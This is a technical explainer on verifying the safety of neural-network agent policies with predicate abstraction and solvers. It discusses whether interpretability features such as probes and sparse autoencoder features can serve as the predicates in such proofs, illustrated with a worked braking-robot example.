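# Using Concepts from Interpretability to Verify the Behavior of AI Agents

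## Verifying an agent's policy, and the case for doing it in human concepts

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every situation the proof covers, including untested ones. In 1949, Alan Turing proved by hand that a short program computes factorials correctly (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Over the past decade, researchers have extended verification to neural networks, including some that steer robots, cars and aircraft. Interpretability, a separate field, studies what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network computes its outputs from them. Interpretability researchers have found internal features that seem to match human concepts, such as a red traffic light or a stop sign.

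Anyone who wants to prove that an agent (a system that acts repeatedly in some environment) never does something unsafe must first describe the agent's situations in statements that are true or false. Such statements are hard to write in terms of camera pixels, but might be easier to write in terms of features that match human concepts, which interpretability could help identify. However, a proof about "person ahead" is worth little if the feature with that label tracks something else, or if the agent's actions depend on other things altogether.

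### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot drives down a corridor toward a person who is standing still. Its state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, consists of the distance d to the person in meters and the speed v in meters per time step. The robot's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the current state or an observation of it, such as a camera image. This policy can pick "hold", which keeps the speed the same, or "brake", which lowers it by 1, down to a minimum of 0. The robot then moves forward at its new speed, so d becomes d − v. Each change of state is a transition, and a chain of transitions from a starting state is a run.

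Albarghouthi defines a safety property as a requirement that a system never reach a bad state. Here the bad states are those with d ≤ 0, in which the robot has hit the person. A counterexample is a concrete case that breaks the property, in this example a run that ends in a collision.

Suppose the policy brakes whenever the distance is at most 3 and holds its speed otherwise. From d = 4 and v = 3, the robot holds its speed and arrives at d = 1. It then brakes to v = 2 and moves to d = −1. Every decision followed the sensible-looking rule "brake when a person is within 3 meters", but the robot still hit the person. If the robot starts more than 3 meters away at a speed of 2 or less, the same policy never causes a collision. The outcome depends on the starting speed, but checking individual decisions against the rule doesn't take speed into account.

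### Single decisions and whole runs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make this difference one of the three axes of their taxonomy in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The survey covers policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Its taxonomy sorts methods by whether each yields a proof or a probability, whether it examines one decision ("step-wise") or a whole run ("multi-step"), and how strong a guarantee it gives.

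Verifying a single decision requires the policy network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy is safe on X if no x in X has f(x) in Y. For the robot, X might contain every sensor reading that a person within 3 meters can produce, including noise, and Y every output in which "hold" scores at least as high as "brake". Some tools translate the network and the violation into logical constraints, and a solver then looks for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the policy is safe on X. Other tools pass the whole set X through the network layer by layer, overestimating the set of possible values at each layer. The final set contains every output the network can produce on X, and usually some that it cannot. If that set does not overlap Y, the policy is safe on X. If it does, the tool may have to split X into smaller pieces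 and try again.

Both approaches can be sound, meaning that anything they prove safe is safe. In the worst case, their computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Neither needs a model of the environment, which is why Marzari and colleagues call single-decision tools the most mature class. It is also why the robot in the corridor would have passed such a tool's check.

Verifying whole runs means proving that, for every starting state s₀ in a set X₀, the state s_t lies outside the unsafe set at every time t ≥ 0. This requires knowing the transitions or bounding them conservatively. Outward rounding also accumulates, because each step starts from the previous step's already enlarged set. Only three methods in the survey's comparison table analyze whole runs, and two of them give probabilities instead of proofs. The field has no standard benchmark for this kind of work.

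Approximate verification is much faster than exact verification. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs on which the policy acts unsafely. A probabilistic method covered about 90% of that region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This works very well for finding and repairing weak spots, but it can't support a claim that something never happens, since the missing tenth may contain the state that matters.

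### Why pixels and activations are poor terms for a safety rule

Writing down X and Y is easy when a network's inputs are named quantities. Albarghouthi gives a well-known example, again from aircraft collision avoidance, in which the network receives distances, speeds and angles, and each part of the property is an inequality on a single number. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the network's own aircraft is flying at a speed of 1,145 or more, and the intruder is flying at 60 or less, then the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. The system takes the action with the lowest score.

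Safety properties are hard to state for camera images. The driving planner built in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) takes a front-camera image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers at three color values per pixel. To state "do not hit a person" over these numbers, someone would have to define the set of all images that show a person ahead, in any clothing, posture and light. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that anyone who could define the set of images showing a stop sign would not need machine learning to detect one. Much work on image networks therefore proves robustness, which means that the output stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given image. Such a proof covers only images close to that one, not all images of people. Albarghouthi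 is among those who think specifying a property is harder than verifying it.

A network often has far fewer activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, than its input has pixels. An inequality on activations is as easy to write as one on pixels, but people usually can't tell what it means because an activation rarely represents just one thing.

One solution is to use a second model. Xie and colleagues train a separate network to detect stop signs and use its output to represent "stop sign" in the property. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) links a vision network's internal representations to those of a model trained on captioned images, so that properties can use ordinary words. Interpretability research suggests that the policy's own activations may already contain usable concepts.

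### Activations, features, probes, autoencoders and steering

In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, four successive blocks of the network combine the camera image with the car's recent motion and intended route into one vector of 384 activations. The planner uses this vector to generate fifty candidate trajectories and score them. Anything in the image that affects the choice of trajectory has to pass through those 384 numbers. In most networks, individual activations are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things.

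A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that interpretability methods treat as one variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) models the activation vector as a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength. Using small artificial networks, it shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, for example five in two dimensions, provided that few are active at once. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Researchers still have no agreed definition of a feature, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's most significant open questions. A feature also doesn't have to match anything people have a word for. *Understanding AI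 from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" for any reusable unit of information, whether or not it can be named. A safety rule needs a narrower kind of concept, a human notion that is true or false of a state.

A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher chose beforehand. The researcher collects examples with and without, say, a person ahead, records the activation vector h for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when a person is there and negative otherwise. The result is a read-out, a rule that turns activations into a truth value. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, so Barez and colleagues class ordinary probing as correlational evidence.

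A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that needs no list of concepts. Its encoder maps an activation vector x of length d to a longer code z, almost all of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as Dz. Training minimizes the error ‖x − Dz‖² while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Researchers label the features after training. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), who apply SAEs to driving models in *Driving the Wrong Way*, begin by looking at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly. The reconstruction is only approximate, and using it in place of the original activations can make a model much worse. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, running on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features, performed only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. For robot policies, *Event-Grounded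 Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that the features will be cleanly separated.

Steering tests whether a feature influences the output. The experimenter changes the feature's value, feeds the altered activations back into the network and records how the output changes. Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to add pedestrians and stop signs and to turn green lights red, and noted which SAE features responded. They then increased the same features directly and measured the planner's braking. The effect had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172. So some features that respond to a pedestrian influence braking, but many have little effect. Because the planner was working on recorded scenes, the experiment doesn't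 show how such a change would affect a moving car.

### The argument from features to safety

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a network's features would let researchers make claims about what the network will never do, since a claim about all behavior needs some way of covering everything the network computes. Verifying one safety property asks for less. It takes a vocabulary, a set of predicates (statements that are true or false of each state) in which someone can write both the property and its proof. The argument for drawing that vocabulary from interpretability has five premises:

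1. The features have definite truth conditions. A fixed rule settles, for every state, whether the predicate is true.
2. The truth conditions match the labels. The predicate "person ahead" is true exactly when a person is ahead.
3. The features capture what decides the policy's actions.
4. The features separate runs that stay safe from runs that do not.
5. A verifier can bound the environment's transitions in the same terms. Given the predicates that hold now and the action, it can list every combination that may hold next.

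If all five premises hold, a proof in this vocabulary also applies to the agent. Barez and colleagues see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety, and the premises divide that gap into parts that researchers can examine separately. Not every use of features requires all five premises.

| Use | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Stopping the robot whenever "person ahead" is true | 1 and 2 |
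| Explaining why the robot braked | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Proving that single decisions of the actual network are safe | 1 and 2 |
| Proving that whole runs are safe | 1, 4 and 5; also 2 for the words in the safety property, and 3 if a description in features replaces the network |

Every use depends on definite truth conditions (premise 1). A feature is a number, and someone has to fix the value above which "person ahead" counts as true. If that value changes between tests, there is no fixed statement to prove.

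If the label is wrong (premise 2), a valid proof can be about the wrong thing. For example, if the feature labeled "person ahead" stays inactive for people in wheelchairs, theorems about "person ahead" don't cover them. Evidence from language models suggests that labels can be fragile. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for cases in which swapping one word for a synonym changes the 20 most active features. The overlap between the features before and after the swap (shared features divided by all features in either set) fell to an average of 0.37 across the layers of GPT-2 with one set of SAEs, and to 0.78 for the newer Gemma 2 2B. Part of the instability comes from the underlying model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these swaps.

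Label accuracy, the agreement between a read-out and the concept it is named after, matters for specification predicates, which appear in the safety property. Auxiliary predicates appear only in the proof, so they can have misleading names, or no names, as long as the proof relies on their actual truth conditions. In the corridor example, the safety property refers only to distance, but the proof also needs the auxiliary predicate "the speed is at most 2".

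Premise 3, that the features capture the policy's decisions, matters more for some verification methods than for others. If a verifier replaces the network with a description in terms of features and proves that description safe, the proof applies to the network only if the two agree. Researchers can sometimes prove this agreement too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find small parts of a vision network, called circuits, that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. A verifier can also keep the network and use predicates only to group states, as predicate abstraction does. Badly chosen features then cannot make an unsafe policy look safe, but they do group together states in which the policy takes different actions, and the verifier may be unable to complete the proof.

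Failing to separate safe runs from unsafe ones (premise 4) likewise can prevent a verifier from proving a true claim, but doesn't lead it to prove a false one. With "the distance is at most 3" as its only predicate, a verifier groups the state d = 4, v = 3, which leads to a collision, with d = 4, v = 2, from which the robot stops in time. It must report a possible collision for both. Adding "the speed is at most 2" separates the two states, but the false alarm for the slower start remains. From d = 4, v = 2 the robot moves to d = 2, v = 2, which is in the same group as d = 1, v = 2. In that last state it is too late to brake, although no run that starts more than 3 meters away at a speed of 2 or less reaches it. A third predicate, "the distance is greater than the robot needs to stop", removes the false alarm. A robot that starts more than 3 meters away and holds speed 2 for one step still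 has more than 1 meter left, and it needs only 1 meter to stop. Once the robot brakes, the predicate stays true because the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount. To be adequate for a given claim, a vocabulary must contain enough such predicates.

Claims about whole runs, unlike claims about single decisions, also need the bound on transitions (premise 5). In the corridor, the bound takes one line of arithmetic to calculate. It is much harder to get for a policy that works from a camera, because each action changes the world, which changes the next image and the activations it produces. The verifier therefore has to bound which images can follow before it can determine which features will be active. Without such a bound, an engineer can still estimate the risk by counting how often recorded runs end badly, but that estimate is not a proof and applies only to the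 conditions of the recordings.

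## How a set of predicates turns a policy into something that can be proved safe

A verifier can rarely check an agent's runs state by state, because even small tasks have too many states. Predicate abstraction avoids this problem by sorting the states into groups and tracking the groups instead of individual states. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) introduced the method for programs and communication protocols. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) extended it to agents that use a neural network to choose actions.

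An abstract state is the set of all concrete states that share the same truth value for each predicate in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of k predicates produces at most 2ᵏ abstract states, however many concrete states there are. The verifier draws an arrow from one abstract state to another whenever the agent can move from at least one concrete state in the first to at least one in the second. An abstract state is a starting state if it contains any concrete starting state, and unsafe if it contains any unsafe concrete state. If no path of arrows leads from a starting abstract state to an unsafe one, the agent is safe.

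### A braking robot

A simplified version of the robot in the corridor is small enough to check by hand. The robot's distance d to an obstacle is a whole number from 0 to 6 and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 21 states. When d ≤ 3, the policy brakes, which lowers v by 1 but not below 0. Otherwise it accelerates, which raises v by 1 but not above 2. Then d falls by the new v. If d ≤ 0, the robot has crashed and the run ends.

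With states written as (d, v), the robot starts at (6, 0), moves through (5, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 1) to (2, 0), and stays there forever, so the policy is safe from this start. The predicates determine whether a verifier can prove this by looking only at groups of states. The table shows what the robot does in each of the 18 states where it has not crashed.

| Abstract state | Transitions | Arrow leads to |
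|---|---|---|
| Far (d ≥ 4) | (6,0)→(5,1), (6,1)→(4,2), (6,2)→(4,2), (5,0)→(4,1) | Far |
| Far (d ≥ 4) | (5,1)→(3,2), (5,2)→(3,2), (4,0)→(3,1), (4,1)→(2,2), (4,2)→(2,2) | Near, with room to stop |
| Near, with room to stop (d ≥ v) | (3,0)→(3,0), (3,1)→(3,0), (3,2)→(2,1), (2,0)→(2,0), (2,1)→(2,0), (2,2)→(1,1), (1,0)→(1,0), (1,1)→(1,0) | Near, with room to stop |
| Near, without room to stop (d < v) | (1,2)→(0,1) | Crashed |

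Suppose first that the vocabulary contains only "near" (d ≤ 3) and "crashed" (d ≤ 0). The last two rows then belong to one abstract state, "near but not crashed". One arrow leads from far to near. Another leads from near to crashed because of the single state (1, 2), in which the robot is 1 unit away at full speed and brakes too late. The proof fails because the graph now contains the path far → near → crashed. This path is a spurious counterexample, since no transition leads to (1, 2) and so no real run follows the path. The robot can reach speed 2 only by accelerating from a distance of at least 4, which leaves it at least 2 units from the obstacle.

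We can now add "room to stop", the predicate that removed the false alarm in the corridor. Here it means d ≥ v, since the robot needs a distance of at least 2 at speed 2 and stops at once at speed 1. The predicate puts (1, 2) in its own abstract state. It does not split "far", because no speed exceeds 2.

The verifier begins at far, which contains the starting state. After accelerating from there, the robot has a speed of at most 2 and a distance of at least 4 − 2 = 2, so it has not crashed and still has room to stop. The only arrows out of far therefore lead back to far and to near with room to stop. From near with room to stop, the policy brakes. If v is 0, nothing changes. If v is 1 or 2, the new distance is d − (v − 1), which is at least 1 because d ≥ v, and the new speed is at most 1. So the only arrow out of this abstract state leads back to it. The one arrow into "crashed" starts at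 near without room to stop, which the robot never enters, so the robot cannot crash. The proof covers all 17 states in the first two groups as possible starts, although the run visits only five.

### What the policy acts on and what the proof needs

The robot's choice of action depends only on "near", so a perfect interpretation of its policy would be one rule, "brake when near". That rule is not enough for the proof, which also needs a predicate that compares the distance with the speed, and the policy ignores speed. A trained network might happen to represent stopping distance in its activations, but it could make exactly the same decisions without doing so.

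The predicates "crashed" and "room to stop" are enough for the proof, without "near". They put the 17 safe states in one group, and every transition from that group leads back into it. The verifier computes these transitions from the actual policy, so the policy's rule affects the proof even if no predicate expresses it. If the verifier allowed both actions in every state, the robot could accelerate at (1, 1) and crash, and the proof would fail.

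Whether "room to stop" is the right predicate also depends on the environment. If the robot's top speed were 3, the state (3, 3) would satisfy d ≥ v, but the robot would brake to (1, 2) and then crash. Nobody could discover this by studying the policy network alone, so anyone looking for a vocabulary of predicates has to consider how the policy and the environment interact.

Graf and Saidi ran into a similar problem with the alternating-bit protocol, in which a sender attaches an alternating bit to its messages so that the receiver can recognize repeats. They wanted to prove that the list of received messages always either equals the list of sent messages or lacks only the latest one. They took their first predicates from the program's guards, the conditions that determine which step it takes, much as "near" determines whether the robot brakes. The tool built a graph of five abstract states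 in 68 seconds, but the graph was too coarse to prove the property. Adding the two equations from the property as predicates didn't help. The proof succeeded after they also added the predicate that the message in the channel is the latest one sent.

Predicates taken from the guards alone were much more effective in a larger case, a file-transfer protocol from Philips. Nineteen of them allow more than half a million combinations of truth values, but the resulting graph had only 475 abstract states. Graf and Saidi used this graph to prove that the sender and receiver give consistent reports on whether a transfer succeeded. The computation took five hours and needed no human guidance, whereas earlier proofs of the protocol had required people to supply strong auxiliary facts. Predicates taken from a system's own decisions are therefore a sensible first guess, though they may not be enough.

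### Why a safe graph means a safe policy

To see that the method is sound, suppose the policy is unsafe. Then some run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ begins in a starting state and ends in an unsafe one. Let A(s) be the abstract state that contains s. The agent moves from s₀ to s₁, so the graph has an arrow from A(s₀) to A(s₁). The same holds for every later step, so the arrows form a path from A(s₀), which is a start, to A(sₙ), which is unsafe. If the graph has no path from a start to an unsafe abstract state, the policy is therefore safe.

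The argument holds whichever predicates the vocabulary contains, and for runs of any length. An agent may act forever, but the graph is finite, so a search through it ends once it has visited every reachable abstract state.

However, an unsafe abstract graph does not imply an unsafe policy, as Vinzent (2022) notes in a dissertation abstract, because an arrow into a group and an arrow out of it may depend on different concrete states in that group. In the first attempt with the robot, the arrow into "near" comes from transitions that end at (3, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 2), while the arrow from "near" to "crashed" starts at (1, 2). The graph joins the two arrows into a path that the robot can't follow.

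Other verification methods that enlarge the set of possible behaviors have the same asymmetry. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verify decision-tree policies by tracking boxes of reachable states, and they note that a "safe" verdict is always a proof but an "unsafe" one may be wrong. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, the researchers tested policies with near-maximal rewards. They could not verify any of these policies for the full 200 steps, and could verify one for only 27. High reward is therefore no substitute for a proof, though these results alone do not show that the policies would ever drop the pole.

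### Putting the network into the transition test

For the braking robot, a person can list every transition. A verifier has to find the arrows without doing so, and for each pair of abstract states it runs a transition test. For an action a, Vinzent and colleagues ask whether any concrete state s meets all of these conditions:

1. s belongs to the first abstract state.
2. The action a is possible in s.
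3. The policy chooses a in s.
4. Carrying out a in s leads to a state in the second abstract state.

Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the third condition, so it covers everything the agent could do. Vinzent and colleagues call their version policy predicate abstraction because it covers only what the policy does. If an action can have several outcomes, such as when a gripper sometimes drops its block, they test each outcome separately, so a proof holds no matter which outcomes occur.

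An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, carries out the test. To see what it receives, take a tiny network that computes the robot's policy. It has one hidden neuron, h = max(d − 3, 0), and it gives "accelerate" the score h and "brake" the score 0.5. At distances up to 3, h is 0 and braking wins. From 4 upward, h is at least 1 and accelerating wins. Writing d′ and v′ for the values after the step, the test for braking from near to crashed consists of these constraints:

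- 0 < d ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 2 (the robot is near and has not crashed)
- h = d − 3 if d ≥ 3, otherwise h = 0 (the neuron)
- 0.5 > h (the network chooses "brake")
- v′ = v − 1 if v ≥ 1, otherwise v′ = 0, and d′ = d − v′ (the robot's motion)
- d′ ≤ 0 (the robot crashes)

The solver finds d = 1 and v = 2, so there is an arrow. With the extra constraint d ≥ v, it finds no solution, so there is no arrow from "near with room to stop" to "crashed".

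A real network adds constraints of the same kind for every neuron. The hidden neurons in the networks that Vinzent and colleagues study are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The solver therefore has two cases to consider for each hidden neuron, and the number of combinations can double with each one added.

Graf and Saidi used a theorem prover called PVS because SMT solvers, as Graf recalls, did not exist at the time. For each predicate, they used the prover to try to show that the predicate must be true after a step, and then that it must be false. If neither attempt succeeded, the tool allowed both possibilities. A weak prover therefore added extra arrows to the graph but never removed a real one, so the result stayed sound.

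Vinzent and colleagues use the same principle to save time. Their general-purpose solver, Z3, almost never finished when it handled the network by itself. Marabou, a specialized solver for ReLU networks, is much faster, but it lets whole-number variables take fractional values. If Marabou finds no solution even then, no whole-number solution exists, and the verifier can leave out the arrow. If it finds a solution with, say, v = 1.5, the verifier runs it again twice, once with v ≤ 1 and once with v ≥ 2, and keeps splitting this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out. This gives exact answers without using Z3 on the network. Accepting Marabou's first answer would also be sound, since it can only add arrows, but it was only slightly faster.

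### Harmless and harmful mistakes in a vocabulary

Suppose we chose the predicate "the speed is an odd number" instead of "room to stop". It splits "near" into two groups, but the state (1, 2) is still in the same group as (3, 2), which the robot does reach. The verifier therefore still raises the false alarm. Some computation is wasted, but the verifier doesn't prove anything false. In general, a poor auxiliary predicate, such as a read-out for "near" that misses some obstacles, only makes the verification less precise.

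All of this assumes that the verifier finds every arrow. If the arrows come from samples, coarse predicates can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose an engineer draws arrows only for the transitions in a recording of the robot's run from (6, 0). With the predicates "near" and "crashed", the graph has arrows from far to far, far to near and near to near, but none to crashed. It would seem to show that the robot is safe from any near starting state, but the robot crashes in one step from (1, 2), which is near.

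A mistake in a specification predicate is more serious, and sound transitions don't protect against it. Suppose the distance sensor sits 2 units behind the robot's front bumper. The robot then touches the obstacle when d = 2, which is where its run ends. The proof that d never falls to 0 is still valid, but it no longer shows that the robot avoids a collision. The verifier can't detect the problem because it uses the definition of "crashed" it is given.

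The starting condition is also part of the specification. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) point out in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that a safety result holds only for the specified starting states, and that the verifier must be run again for any others. If the condition omits situations the agent will meet in practice, the proof does not cover them.

### What the method has proved

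Vinzent and colleagues tested policy predicate abstraction in 2022 on four planning tasks. For each version of a task, they trained policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and they limited each verification attempt to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. They compared policy predicate abstraction with two simpler methods. One lists every state the policy can reach. The other, bounded model checking, uses a solver to search for an unsafe run of one step, then two steps, and so on, adding a copy of the network for each step.

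| Task | Unsafe if | Predicate abstraction | Listing all states | Longest runs checked by bounded model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | The car hits a wall | No proof until the predicates separate every state | Under 1 second | 7 to 12 steps |
| Blocksworld, 6 or 8 blocks | Too many blocks are on the table | Safe from all starts | Out of memory | 4 to 6 steps |
| 8-puzzle | A tile is in a forbidden position | Safe from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starts | Out of memory | 0 to 7 steps |

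The remaining 61 starts in the 8-puzzle could be real dangers or false alarms. At least one of the puzzle policies is unsafe, since bounded model checking found a two-step run to a forbidden position. In the fourth task, a truck carries packages across a bridge with a weight limit. The task has more than 11.7 million starting states, according to the technical report by Vinzent and colleagues. Predicate abstraction was extremely slow on this task with small vocabularies, while bounded model checking found that two of the three policies can overload the bridge in a single step. Bounded model checking is therefore good at finding short failures. But unlike predicate abstraction, which proved safety in Blocksworld, it can't prove that a policy is safe beyond the number of steps it has checked.

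The success in Blocksworld depended on choosing the right predicates. Vinzent and colleagues supplied all of them by hand, each in the form "variable v is at least c". They started with a few and added more by repeatedly halving each variable's range, until the predicates distinguished every possible value. They also decided which variables to refine first. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, an extra variable records the cost of moving each piece, which rises when a move fails. They guessed that these costs mattered least for safety and added their predicates last. The Blocksworld proofs succeeded exactly when every predicate was in place except those about costs.

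Some of the policies take costs into account when they choose a move, but the proof can ignore costs. This is the reverse of "room to stop". If an interpretability researcher found a strong "move cost" feature in such a network, the feature would be real but wouldn't help prove this property.

The verifier ran fastest with an intermediate number of predicates. In the two Blocksworld tasks, this was 40% and 56% of the full set, again where only the cost predicates were missing. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann explain that with few predicates, each abstract state covers a large region of the network's inputs, in which many neurons can be either on or off, so each call to the solver is slow. Adding predicates makes the regions smaller and the calls faster. It also rules out more of the transitions that the policy never makes, so the verifier has fewer abstract states to visit. Past a certain point,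 though, the number of abstract states grows exponentially, and the added work outweighs the time saved. In the extreme case, each abstract state contains a single concrete state, and the verifier has to check states one at a time.

A fixed policy can make the graph smaller, because it takes only one action in each state and so reaches fewer abstract states. With larger sets of predicates, this sometimes saved more time than reasoning about the network took, so verifying the policy was faster than ordinary predicate abstraction of the same task with no policy. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this result depends on the small size of their networks.

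In an outside review, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues judged that the method has limited applicability because it needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task. They considered the hand-written predicates an even bigger drawback. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also called these predicates the central weakness of the 2022 results, and automated the writing of predicates by deriving new ones from each failed proof.

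*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to actions with random outcomes, where it bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability is between 17% and 19%. The method completed the analysis for 16 of 32 test cases, while general-purpose tools for probabilistic systems finished only one. The networks were no larger than in earlier work on the method. All had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, which makes them far smaller than the driving planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied.

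In these tasks, the network's inputs are the variables that describe the state, so a predicate like "the truck carries at least two packages" has an exact meaning without any analysis of the network's internals. A policy that works from camera images doesn't have such variables as inputs, so someone has to define a predicate like "near" before a solver can use it.

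## Turning an internal feature into a predicate with a definite meaning

A policy that works from camera images computes many activations, none of which is true or false. To turn them into a predicate such as "near", an engineer has to choose a label and a read-out, which consists of a layer of the network, a direction or SAE feature in that layer, and a threshold. Fixing the read-out gives the predicate definite truth conditions, as premise 1 requires. Premise 2 requires those conditions to match the label, which is much harder to establish.

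### A feature that is right in 94% of states

Suppose the braking robot now sees the obstacle through a camera, and motion blur makes obstacles look farther away at higher speeds. One direction in its network takes the value n = 4 − d − v/2. The policy brakes when n > 0 and accelerates otherwise. In 17 of the 18 states before a crash, this gives the same action as the old rule, "brake when d ≤ 3". In the other state, where d = 3 and v = 2, n is 0, so the robot keeps its top speed instead of braking.

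An engineer who labels this feature "near" will find that the label is correct in 17 of the 18 states, or 94%. Yet the robot now crashes every time it leaves its usual starting state. It moves from (6, 0) through (5, 1) to (3, 2), continues at full speed to (1, 2), brakes too late and ends at (0, 1). One could wrongly prove this agent safe by assuming that the feature matches the true concept, and so that the policy brakes whenever d ≤ 3. A verifier that runs the transition test on the actual network would find the move from (3, 2) to (1, 2) and report the crash.

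Changing the threshold, t, changes which errors occur. In the table below, precision is the share of states with n > t in which the obstacle is near, and recall is the share of the nine near states in which n > t. Low precision means many false positives, and low recall means many misses.

| Threshold t | States where n > t | Precision | Recall | Right in | Run from (6, 0) if the policy brakes when n > t |
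|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Near states except (3, 1) and (3, 2) | 100% | 78% | 16 of 18 | Crashes |
| 0 | Near states except (3, 2) | 100% | 89% | 17 of 18 | Crashes |
| −0.25 | All near states and (4, 0) | 90% | 100% | 17 of 18 | Stops at (2, 0) |
| −0.75 | All near states, (4, 0) and (4, 1) | 82% | 100% | 16 of 18 | Stops at (2, 0) |

The thresholds 0 and −0.25 are equally accurate, but the robot would stop in time only if its policy switched at −0.25. An engineer can define the predicate with the lower threshold so that it covers every near state, but the robot still won't stop in time because its policy still switches at 0.

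Label accuracy also doesn't measure whether a mistake matters. A feature that misses exactly one of the nine near states is 94% accurate, whichever state it misses. Starting from (6, 0), the robot crashes only if the missed state is (3, 2) or (2, 1). If the feature misses (2, 0), the robot moves forward one unit and still stops, and it never reaches the other six. A single false positive never causes a crash in this example, since braking early leaves more room, but one at (6, 0) would keep the robot standing there forever.

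The measured accuracy also depends on which states the engineer counts. If the robot brakes correctly, it soon stops at (2, 0) and stays there. In a recording of its first 100 states, the faulty feature is wrong only once, so it scores 99%.

Whether misses or false positives are worse depends on the predicate's role in the claim. If the claim is that the agent never reaches a state where the predicate holds, misses are worse, because the proof doesn't rule out the states that the read-out misses. False positives only make the claim harder to prove. But false positives are worse when the predicate is an assumption. For example, if a proof covers only runs that begin when "path clear" is true, and the robot sets off whenever the read-out fires, each false positive starts a run that the proof doesn't cover.

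### Fixing the truth conditions in a real network

The robot's feature is a single number that depends only on the current state, but features in larger networks are rarely this simple. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each layer of these policies computes a separate vector for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action. A feature can fire at an image patch without firing at an action, so "fires somewhere" and "fires at an action position" are different predicates, and the researchers treat the position as part of the feature's meaning.

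If a network has a memory, its activations also depend on earlier inputs, so a predicate defined on them can be true at one moment and false at another in the same surroundings. A verifier can give the predicate a definite meaning again by including the memory in the state, but this makes the state space much larger. Sensor noise causes a similar problem, because one robot position can produce many slightly different images.

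The truth conditions of a predicate based on an SAE feature depend on the rule the SAE uses to determine which features are on. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the main designs. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is on when its score is positive. In a JumpReLU SAE, it is on when its score exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input, so whether "person ahead" is on depends partly on how strongly unrelated features respond. A BatchTopK SAE ranks scores across a whole batch of inputs during training, but in use it applies one fixed threshold so that a state's truth value doesn't change with the batch.

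The activation level at which an SAE counts a feature as on may differ from the level at which the feature's label fits. Ahmed and colleagues note that a feature's weak activations tend to be spread over many kinds of scene, while its strong activations come from a few similar-looking scenes. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) proposes detecting concepts from only the strongest activations. It also suggests that the sparsity penalty in SAE training may shrink the contrast between strong and moderate activations, which would make a good threshold harder to find.

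*From Input to Output* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence for labeling a feature. Input-side methods use the examples that activate the feature, and output-side methods use its effect on what the model produces. The same feature could therefore be labeled "obstacle ahead" based on its inputs and "slow down" based on its effects. A safety property about obstacles requires the input-side label, and that label must be correct in every state, including those that no example covers.

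Checking every state requires computing the set of states on which the read-out fires, which can be very hard. For the robot, this set is the part of a grid on one side of a straight line. In a ReLU network, each neuron before the chosen layer can double the number of cases to consider, as in the transition test. With a TopK SAE, a solver must also check that fewer than k other features score higher, which in a dictionary of 12,288 features means comparing the feature with 12,287 others.

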